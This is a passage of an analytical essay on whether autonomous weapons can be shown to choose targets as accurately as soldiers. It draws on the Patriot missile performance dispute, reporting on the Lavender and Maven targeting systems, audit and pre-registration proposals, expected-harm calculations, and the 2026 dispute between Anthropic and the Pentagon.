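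The other document credited Patriot with destroying a warhead unless someone found damage on the ground, although some units had not looked for any. The document relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and covered about a third of the engagements there. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, by which time people had often filled the crater and removed the debris.

The Army also defined success generously. It counted a Scud that landed outside the protected area as a success if it believed that Patriot had diverted it, while Israel counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. *Placebo Defense* (Mitchell 2000) reports that an Army general eventually said a "successful intercept" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had "passed in the sky".

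The people who evaluated the Patriot missile's wartime performance had an interest in the result. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, they were a small team from the Patriot programme office, related Army offices and Raytheon, the missile's manufacturer. The Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for analysis.

All these figures measure whether Patriot stopped a Scud. The committee's report also found that at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots fired, or about 71 missiles, went after debris or false targets, which is a better measure of how well the system and its crews chose targets. The Army's 70 percent assessment did not include this rate.

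### The recorders that American units left off

American commanders could have collected better data by using portable recorders, as Israeli commanders did. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and that the Americans decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

The Israeli recordings revealed a serious fault in Patriot's timekeeping. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, and converting that count into seconds introduced a tiny error that grew the longer the system ran. After 100 hours the error was about a third of a second, which shifted the area where the radar looked for a Scud by 687 metres. Restarting the computer cleared the error and took 60 to 90 seconds.

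The Israeli data reached the Patriot project office on 11 February 1991, and the office released corrected software five days later. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. Recording a weapon's performance can therefore save soldiers who depend on it, as well as help outsiders check official claims.

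### Theodore Postol and the television videos

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the Army without using its secret data. He first compared damage in Israel before and after Patriot arrived. The damage had increased, which could have been chance but was hard to reconcile with a 96 percent success rate.

Postol and his colleague George Lewis then studied news videos. A video camera takes 30 pictures a second, and a Scud could travel roughly 30 to 70 metres between pictures, so a video can't show exactly how close a Patriot came. They called an attempt a clear miss only if the Scud appeared at least three times the distance it travelled between pictures from the centre of the Patriot's explosion, far beyond the range at which the pellets were likely to destroy it. They also looked for a flash on the ground, which suggested that the warhead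 had survived and exploded.

They scored between 27 and 29 engagements, because two of the videos may have shown Scuds they had already counted. They found 26 to 28 failures and no destroyed warheads. The Army counted only 18 failures in all 44 engagements, so the two counts conflict even if Patriot succeeded in every unfilmed engagement.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist, argued that the videos can make a hit look like a miss, because the gap between frames makes an explosion appear late and behind the Scud. Experts consulted by GAO (1992) also called the videos unreliable for counting hits. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, pointed out that Scud warheads would have devastated populated areas if they had exploded there, and that such devastation was largely absent.

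Sullivan and colleagues reviewed Postol and Lewis's method and found most of the technical objections weak, though they did not measure the videos themselves. Zimmerman and two Raytheon authors, Stein and Kantelis, replied at length in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999). The misses Postol and Lewis measured were so large that the gap between video frames can hardly explain them all, so Patriot probably stopped few Scuds. Comparing results for each Scud would have shown where the two sides disagreed, but the Army's scores for individual Scuds were still secret eight years after the war.

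### Six questions, and Lavender's 90 percent

The Patriot dispute suggests six questions to ask about any accuracy figure:

1. What did they count?
2. Who decided which cases were right?
3. How did they choose the cases?
4. In what conditions did they collect them?
5. With whom did they compare the result?
6. Who could have refused to endorse it?

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the system's choices by hand and found it 90 percent accurate at identifying links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without studying the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending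 about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

The army rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, saying it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The statement included no accuracy figure of its own.

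| Question | What is known about Lavender's 90 percent |
|---|---|
| What did they count? | Reportedly, links to Hamas among people whom the system had marked |
| Who decided which cases were right? | The army's own intelligence staff, by unknown rules |
| How did they choose the cases? | Reportedly at random, but the exact number is unknown |
| In what conditions? | Gaza, in about the first two weeks of the war |
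| Compared with whom? | No known figure for analysts working without Lavender |
| Who could have refused? | No known reviewer outside the army |

If the staff sampled people whom Lavender had marked, the 90 percent is its precision, meaning that about one marked person in ten had no such link. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 mistakes. The 90 percent figure wouldn't show how many militants Lavender missed, or what share of Gaza's civilians it wrongly marked.

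The size of the sample is a fairly minor problem. If the staff checked 300 people and approved 270, sampling error would put the true figure between about 86 and 93 percent. The labels matter more, because a clerk or police officer may be linked to Hamas without being a lawful target. If one in ten of the people they approved was such a person, only 81 percent of those marked would be fighters. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name.

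The sources also said that the army sometimes used a broader definition of "Hamas operative", which added people to the list. A sample checked under a narrow definition wouldn't show how accurate the longer list was.

The biggest gap in comparing Lavender with soldiers is the lack of an accuracy figure for human analysts. Analysts working without Lavender might have been right 80 percent of the time, or 98 percent. Even if they were no more accurate than Lavender, the system could lead to more deaths by making targets easier to find. If an army attacks ten times as many people with the same precision, it will attack ten times as many by mistake.

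The figure still rests on the officers' account. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by a London defence institute nearly nine months into the war, argued that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without full access to the army's systems. The reported sampling method is reasonable, and the officers had no obvious reason to invent a number that made the system look fairly accurate. These are reasons to believe that the army did such a check, but not that nine in ten of the people on the list were fighters.

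### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, while a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) cites reports of at least 175. There is no accuracy figure to check in this case, but outsiders have tried to find out whether AI contributed to the error.

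It is clearer who fired than why. Two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) said a preliminary US military inquiry had found that the United States carried out the strike. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe it was an American missile. By September the military had not officially accepted responsibility.

The best explanation so far for the school bombing is a mistake in the records, which can happen without any AI. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the inquiry, reported in June that an American analyst had noticed in 2019 that a site listed as an Iranian naval facility was actually a school. The analyst recorded this in a tool that had no connection to the official target database, so the correction never reached commanders. This account relies on a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the Russian state broadcaster RT, *Probe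 Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026).

AI may still have contributed. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's report. Its headline overstates the finding, because AI overreliance was reportedly only one of several causes and is a mistake by the people using AI.

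Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the American targeting platform, had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, which is possible even if Maven recommended the school.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This general warning doesn't establish what happened in Minab. In late October, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and the part AI played was unresolved.

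Outsiders still can't tell what Maven displayed about the site, whether it had access to the 2019 correction, or how long anyone spent checking its recommendation, so they can't say whether to count the strike as a machine's error or a human one. If Maven repeated a false entry in the database, analysts using the same database might have made the same mistake. The military could test this by giving two groups of analysts old files that contain known errors, letting only one group use Maven, and counting how many errors each group catches.

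US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could help because software that compares new images with old records might detect that a naval building has become a school. But outsiders would need the same secret records to check whether it works.

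### Why armies keep weaknesses secret

Militaries have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a weapon's weaknesses would save the enemy the work of finding out how to hide its trucks or trick the weapon into attacking civilians.

A weapon's reputation can also be useful. The United States wanted to keep Israel out of the Gulf War, and Patriot calmed the Israeli public and helped Israel's leaders resist pressure to join. Even Postol told Mitchell there was a good argument for not revealing Patriot's failures during the war.

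These reasons weaken after a war, especially once engineers have fixed or replaced the weapon. Secrecy can also endanger an army's own side. The House Committee on Government Operations warned that soldiers might rely on Patriot to destroy almost all incoming missiles when it might miss almost all of them. Officials can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Mitchell reports attempts to classify Postol's first article after its publication, even though it relied on damage reports from Israeli newspapers.

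An enemy would gain little from knowing how a test defined an error, how many trials it included or who labelled the cases, but a great deal from a list of the disguises that fooled the weapon. The overall rate of wrongful attacks falls between these in sensitivity. It wouldn't help an enemy work out how to hide, but it is less useful to the public without a breakdown by conditions.

### Checking a claim without publishing the weaknesses

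An army can publish its test protocol before the trials begin and still keep the exact test scenes secret. The protocol would state what counts as an error, how testers will choose cases, how many trials they will run, what result counts as a pass, and which soldiers will do the same task for comparison. With such a protocol, the Army could not have quietly widened the definition of "intercept" to include two missiles passing in the sky.

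The army can also commit itself to results that it isn't ready to reveal. It can publish only a hash of them, the same kind of code that can seal an engagement log, and release the results years later. It would need to add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the file contained only the number of errors in 2,995 trials, an enemy could hash all 2,996 possible answers and see which one matched.

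The army might still run ten trials, publish a hash of each results file, and later release only the best one. To prevent this, it should register every trial in advance and set a date for releasing each file.

A hash can't show that the results are true, so someone with access to the secret records has to check them. Auditors with security clearance can do this. GAO and the Congressional Research Service both saw the Army's classified data on Patriot and published unclassified reviews. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) did similar work on other weapons, and found that many claims about stealth aircraft, Tomahawk missiles and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify. Such audits are probably the best model for autonomous weapons because the auditors didn't work for the Army or the manufacturers, though they can only check data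 that someone recorded.

Legislative committees can call witnesses and put pressure on a ministry. After a House subcommittee began to investigate, the Army redid its Patriot analysis and lowered its figures. Committees have less influence when a ministry delays. Senator Schiff's office demanded the complete, unredacted Minab investigation in a letter dated 13 July 2026, but the investigation was still unpublished in October.

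Committees also depend on military staff to look for mistakes, but there may be too few staff to review thousands of strikes. In a Senate hearing, Senator Mark Kelly said he understood that Central Command had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*.

Allies could set up centres to test each other's weapons on secret sets of scenes and report the scores to both governments. In 1991 Israel had a strong reason to find out whether Patriot worked, because Scuds were landing on its cities. Its studies credited Patriot with destroying at most one or two warheads, far fewer than the US Army claimed, but Israel didn't officially release them. An ally might also hesitate to fail a weapon if it had bought the same one or depended on the weapon's owner for protection.

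Independent researchers can count casualties without access to secret records. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which had increased. Such a count can cast doubt on a claim that AI makes strikes safer, but can't by itself show that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the kinds of target may also have changed.

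Calculating an error rate from these counts is even harder. Airwars tracked some 300 incidents of civilian harm in the Iran war, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a total of 13,000 targets struck in the first month. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2.3 percent, but the result means very little because the two numbers may cover different periods, Airwars often couldn't tell whether the United States or Israel was responsible, and some incidents probably never came to its attention. Auditors would also need the military's own records to separate targets that software proposed from targets that people found themselves.

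## What follows if equal performance cannot be certified

Suppose that nobody, inside an army or outside it, can show that an autonomous weapon chooses targets as well as soldiers do. The performance objection might then never go away, by the following argument:

1. An army may use an autonomous weapon only if someone has shown that it makes wrongful attacks no more often than soldiers doing the same task.
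2. Nobody can show this for weapons used in war.
3. Therefore armies may not use autonomous weapons.
4. Since no evidence could lift this prohibition, the performance objection is permanent in effect, even though it is contingent.

People who demand proof that autonomous weapons match soldiers at choosing targets often think such proof is possible, while those who doubt it often ask for something weaker.

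### Who accepts each premise

Several supporters of autonomous weapons accept something like the demand for proof. Arkin held in 2020 that armies should wait to use them until someone had demonstrated a humanitarian benefit. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2016) sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban", but they want governments to license these weapons only after thorough testing and inspection. In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, Zając (2024) also opposes a universal ban, but would deploy only weapons that had passed rigorous and realistic tests, and accepts that every design may fail them for a time. These tests would measure compliance with the law of war, so a weapon could pass them and still make more mistakes than soldiers.

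Regan and Davidovic (2023) argue in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* that a duty to test weapons follows from the ethics of preparing for war. A state that fields a poorly tested weapon raises the risk of starting a war by accident and of killing innocent people. It may also frighten its rivals into fielding poorly tested weapons of their own. Regan and Davidovic think testers should compare a weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing the same job. But they would accept some risk of failure if the weapon failed in ways that did little harm, so they ask for less than proof that it performs as well as a human.

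They also give reasons to doubt that proof is possible, calling the range of situations to test "immense, if not infinite". A longer report by Davidovic and Regan, *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, adds that nobody can fully replicate the conditions of war before fielding a weapon. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, concludes that the reliability of autonomous weapons in operations "cannot be fully assured". But nobody can fully assure the reliability of soldiers either, and parity requires only that machines do no worse than soldiers.

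Campaigners for a ban come closest to the conclusion. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) repeats the group's long-standing warning that autonomous weapons could put civilians in grave danger. But the group also opposes the weapons in principle, so its case for a ban doesn't depend on equal performance being impossible to prove.

### Soldiers take no such test

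Armies don't certify soldiers to this standard either. They train recruits and teach them the law of war, but no army is known to require a recruit to complete 299 realistic encounters with civilians without an error. If an army may deploy a 19-year-old soldier whose error rate is unknown, why may it not deploy a machine under the same uncertainty?

Every copy of a program shares the same faults, whereas differences between soldiers average out across an army. Regan and Davidovic also warn that autonomous weapons could turn the small mistakes common in any war into catastrophes before people could intervene, especially if the enemy's machines responded to those mistakes. When a soldier fires at the wrong truck, by contrast, someone nearby can often tell him to stop.

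This is a good reason to ask more of a program than of one recruit, but not to leave soldiers untested. Armies could answer the charge of unfairness by measuring soldiers' errors on the same task, which a comparison requires anyway.

A lack of proof isn't evidence that machines are worse than soldiers, since a good weapon can easily fail a test that allows no errors. But the demand for proof is a rule for what to do while nobody knows, like the rule that keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has tested it, and it doesn't assume that unproved weapons are bad.

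Such rules can do harm by delaying the use of weapons that would make fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers do. If soldiers wrongly attack 2 percent of the protected people they encounter and a machine would attack only 1 percent, waiting leads to 100 extra wrongful attacks in every 10,000 encounters. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that we would have strong moral reasons to use weapons that reliably obeyed the law of war, because fewer soldiers and drone pilots would suffer psychological harm or carry the guilt of a wrongful killing. This argument assumes that the weapons are reliable, so it is little help in deciding what to do before anyone knows whether they are.

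### When strangers bear the risk

Simpson and Müller ask what could justify exposing civilians to a risk they never agreed to. They point out that nobody can build a bridge that will survive every possible flood, so somebody has to decide how reliable it must be. They call this standard the tolerance level. For an autonomous weapon, the tolerance level might, for example, allow one attack on a civilian for every 100 on combatants.

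They set two conditions. Civilians must face less risk from an army that uses the weapons than from an all-human army, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. A weapon that only matched soldiers would therefore not be good enough. The first condition concerns the total risk to civilians, not the error rate per encounter. If machines wrongly attacked civilians half as often per encounter as soldiers do, but encountered three times as many, the total risk would rise by half.

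One objection is that civilians gain nothing from exposure to a new danger. Simpson and Müller reply that this danger should be compared with the dangers those civilians already face in the war. A new dam above a village might burst, but the villagers are still safer if it prevents floods that were more likely to drown them. They then extend an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people face a deadly risk, to ask whether it matters who benefits.

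| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it is objectionable because a million people face five times their original risk so that others can be safer. Simpson and Müller argue that good autonomous weapons would be like policy G, because the attacker's soldiers would escape the risk entirely but the other country's civilians would be safer too. Policy H would be fairer, but the technology doesn't make it possible.

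This argument is convincing if the risk falls for every group of civilians, but a good average could hide a group for whom it rises. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 2 percent of the civilians they encounter. A machine wrongly attacks 0.5 percent of most civilians, but 20 percent of the one in 20 who wear a certain kind of traditional clothing. Its overall error rate is about 1.5 percent, which is better than the soldiers' rate, yet people in that clothing face ten times the risk they would face from soldiers. This is policy F, so testers would have to check each group separately, which takes many more trials.

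Zając divides the burden of proof between supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. Supporters must show that each design can obey the law of war, because that law already balances military needs against civilian safety and allows no further trade-offs. Opponents must justify any other reason for a ban, because they are asking threatened countries such as Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea to give up a means of defence.

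It seems right that supporters should have to answer the performance objection, because the army chooses to use the weapon, controls the tests and holds the records, while the civilians at risk do none of these things. But it doesn't follow that the army has to be certain the weapon performs as well as soldiers do.

### Acting without certainty

Suppose an army expects 10,000 encounters with protected people, and its soldiers would wrongly attack 2 percent of them, or 200. Assessors think there is a 90 percent chance that a machine's error rate is 1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it is 5 percent. The expected number of wrongful attacks by the machine is

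0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 500 = 140.

An official who wanted as few wrongful attacks as possible could choose the machine without being sure that it was better. But if the bad possibility is an error rate of 20 percent, the expected number is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 290.

The official should now keep the soldiers, even though the machine is still 90 percent likely to be better than they are.

| Bad error rate | Expected wrongful attacks if it has a 10% chance | Chance at which machine and soldiers are equal |
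|---|---|---|
| 5% | 140 | 25% |
| 20% | 290 | 5.3% |
| 50% | 590 | 2.0% |

The decision can depend on very fine judgements. With a bad rate of 20 percent, an assessor who saw a 5 percent chance of that rate would expect 195 wrongful attacks and choose the machine. An assessor who put the chance at 6 percent would expect 214 and choose the soldiers. Assessors rarely have evidence good enough to tell 5 percent from 6, and a developer has an interest in the lower number.

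Even a short test can show that a very high error rate is unlikely. A machine that errs 20 percent of the time has about a 1 percent chance of completing 20 trials without an error, so 20 error-free trials would lower the assessors' probability that the machine is this bad from 10 percent to about 0.2 percent. But the trials must include whatever causes the errors. If the machine errs that often only after the enemy has given tarpaulins to farmers, error-free trials without tarpaulins leave the danger as likely as before.

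The army can also limit the harm by finding the fault quickly. Suppose it discovered the 20 percent error rate after 500 encounters and went back to using soldiers. In the bad case, there would then be 100 wrongful attacks by the machine and 190 by soldiers, instead of 2,000 by the machine, and the expected total would fall from 290 to 119. An army that discovers its mistakes quickly can justify using a weapon on weaker evidence than one that doesn't. But armies rarely visit the places they have bombed to find out who died, so few could honestly make this argument.

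### Where proof may be possible

Parity may never be shown for weapons that pick out fighters among civilians in a city, but it might be for weapons that attack warships in the open sea, so the claim that nobody can show it is too broad. Simpson and Müller expected some weapons to meet their conditions in air-to-air combat, under water, in space and in nearly uninhabited areas. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016), a firm critic, grants that doubts about distinction don't rule out limited roles against particular kinds of target, but considers using the weapons against infantry or insurgents in cities unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future.

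Zając gives the example of robot fighters in airspace closed to civilian traffic. In modern long-range air combat, crews can't surrender except by bailing out, so every enemy aircraft in the zone is a lawful target. One such case refutes the claim that all autonomous weapons must break the law of war. But it doesn't show that the robots choose targets as well as human pilots do, because friendly aircraft would be in the same zone and the robots might attack them. The Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Testers could measure this danger by repeatedly flying friendly aircraft past the robots' sensors with the missiles disconnected, and giving human pilots the same test.

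Some of Simpson and Müller's cases are harder. They imagined weapons that would patrol areas held by ISIS and attack only pickup trucks carrying heavy machine guns. They accepted that fighters would soon learn what camouflage worked, but thought the weapons still acceptable. Whether they are right depends on how the weapons' owner responds to the camouflage. If fighters covered their guns and the owner began attacking covered pickups, the weapons would kill farmers.

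Heather Roff and David Danks raise the separate problem of whether soldiers can trust these weapons. Their paper *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* distinguishes two kinds of trust. We trust a tool because it is predictable, and we trust a comrade in an unforeseen situation because we know his values, usually from having worked with him. Davidovic and Regan quote Roff and Danks's 2018 argument that the better a weapon learns and adapts, the harder it is for its human teammates to identify its values. If so, soldiers would be least able to predict the weapons that cope best with surprises.

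The inability to certify equal performance is a serious difficulty for machines that make their own plans, which Roff and Danks thought would probably arrive soon. It matters much less for a gun that shoots down missiles, which only needs to be predictable. Whether soldiers trust a machine is also a separate question from whether it performs as well as they do. Operators of the Patriot missile system trusted its software too much in 2003, and soldiers could also distrust a machine that made fewer mistakes than they did.

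### Evidence that only combat can provide

Even where proof seems possible, some of the evidence comes only from war, because testers can't fully imitate an enemy who is trying to stay alive. If an army needs that evidence before it may use a weapon in combat, but can get it only by using the weapon in combat, it can never use the weapon.

An army can learn a lot about an autonomous weapon in a real war before letting it attack by itself, so the problem of having to deploy the weapon to test it is smaller than it looks. The army can first run the software alongside human pilots without acting on its output. It can then let the machine propose targets for a person to approve, and count how often it proposes civilian ones, such as a bus. Enemies also adapt at this stage. Russian troops, for example, put stripes on their trucks to counter drones whose strikes reportedly needed a person's authorisation.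 But these stages can't show everything a weapon would do when nobody could stop it, or how an enemy would exploit the lack of a human check.

Regan and Davidovic recommend continuing in small steps. An army would at first approve only some of the machine's functions, then slowly let it do riskier tasks unsupervised, as hospitals do with trainee doctors. Simpson and Müller use a similar comparison when they discuss who is responsible for a weapon's mistakes, saying that it is negligent to let a learner driver drive alone. The comparison doesn't fit a drone that has lost its radio link, because nobody can take control of it the way a driving instructor can take the wheel.

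The army could set a limit in advance on the harm done in the first unsupervised stage. Suppose it allows 300 encounters with protected people and will withdraw the machine after ten wrongful attacks. If the machine errs 2 percent of the time, as soldiers do, the army has about an 8 percent chance of withdrawing it through bad luck. A machine that errs 10 percent of the time would reach the limit after about 100 encounters on average. Without the limit, it would make about 30 wrongful attacks over the whole stage. It would still have attacked ten people or objects that the law protects before being withdrawn, and the limit works only if the army learns of each attack before the next one happens.

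If the army's purpose is to find out whether the weapon is safe, this stage is an experiment on people who haven't consented. Simpson and Müller's argument would permit it if the civilians were safer than they would be with soldiers, but that is what the experiment is meant to establish. The expected-harm calculation partly resolves this, because it requires only that the army have good reason to expect fewer wrongful attacks from the weapon than from soldiers in the same operation. That can make a stage defensible, though the civilians still haven't agreed to it.

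An army could do more to make such a stage fair. It could use the machine only for missions that soldiers would otherwise have carried out, so that the trial didn't add to the number of attacks, and give an independent body the power to stop the trial. It could also compensate victims, since Simpson and Müller accept that a drug company may owe compensation for side effects even when nobody is to blame. The Arms Control Association reports that a bill approved by a US Senate committee in June 2026 would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records would help officials decide whether to move to the next stage. The bill's passage was uncertain, and the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the operational testing office's funding by two-thirds.

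A navy could build the record needed for certification by first using autonomous weapons unsupervised far out at sea, with little danger to civilians. But that record would be a poor guide to how the weapons would perform in a city, where the first unsupervised use would always risk residents' lives.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of whether AI was reliable enough for autonomous weapons led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to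 drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgment of professional troops. His objection depended on how reliable the systems were at the time. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on making AI systems more reliable.

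Anthropic's statement gave no error rate for Claude or for soldiers, and no threshold at which the company would change its position. Amodei had told the Pentagon by email that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models, including how they fail. A developer is well placed to know how its models fail, but without figures outsiders can't check the claim or tell when the objection no longer applies. The statement also concerned frontier AI systems, so it isn't evidence against a simple program that recognises only warships.

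The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military uses its technology. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. The Pentagon didn't claim that Claude was as good as soldiers. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the Associated Press' *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*.

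Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued in a podcast that the danger of autonomous weapons depends on how they are used, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said an automatic counterattack in space would carry little risk if the United States had 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile. He also asked who could object to a laser that automatically shot down drones attacking a base full of sleeping soldiers.

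The performance objection is weak for these uses, though a laser could still hit a friendly aircraft. Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions for missile defence and for a drone swarm, but that exceptions wouldn't work because nobody could predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of this account. A supplier's contract may be a bad place to decide which uses to allow, but somebody has to judge each use separately, because success against missiles in space is no evidence about a drone swarm over a town. Michael said the military was developing procedures to match the level of autonomy to the risk, which would also require this.

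The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court upheld a designation under a different statute, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Both courts ruled on the government's powers, not on whether Claude could choose targets as well as soldiers do.

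The dispute was mostly about future weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon, and that Congress had passed no law on how reliable the Pentagon's AI models must be. Without such a law or a published standard, Anthropic and the Pentagon could each decide what "reliable enough" meant.

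### Whether the objection is still contingent

Suppose machines make fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers in cities, but nobody can ever find this out. The objection that machines kill the wrong people more often would then be false. People could still object that nobody has shown machines to be as good as soldiers, but that objection is contingent too, because it would no longer apply if someone produced the evidence.

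If a perfect witness saw every attack in a war and reported that autonomous weapons had made half as many wrongful attacks as soldiers, someone who objected to the weapons only for lack of proof would accept them, at least for wars like that one. Someone who agreed with Christof Heyns that a machine can't do justice to the gravity of killing would still reject them. The two objections are therefore different, even if both lead to the same policy for a century because there is no such witness.

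People who object to autonomous weapons because equal performance has not been proven should say what evidence would satisfy them, including how many trials, in what conditions and with what margin. If they would reject any evidence that anyone could collect, their objection is in practice one of principle, and they should defend it as one. Governments that want to use the weapons should likewise say in advance what results would make them stop.

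How long the objection lasts also depends on why equal performance can't be proved. If an army hasn't measured its soldiers' errors or won't show its records to auditors, it can change that. But no army can stop an enemy from inventing a new trick after the tests, or make a mortar spotter on the phone look different from a civilian calling home. For weapons meant to find such spotters, the objection could last as long as fighters look like civilians. A treaty could prohibit those uses now and let states reopen the question if someone found a way to test them.
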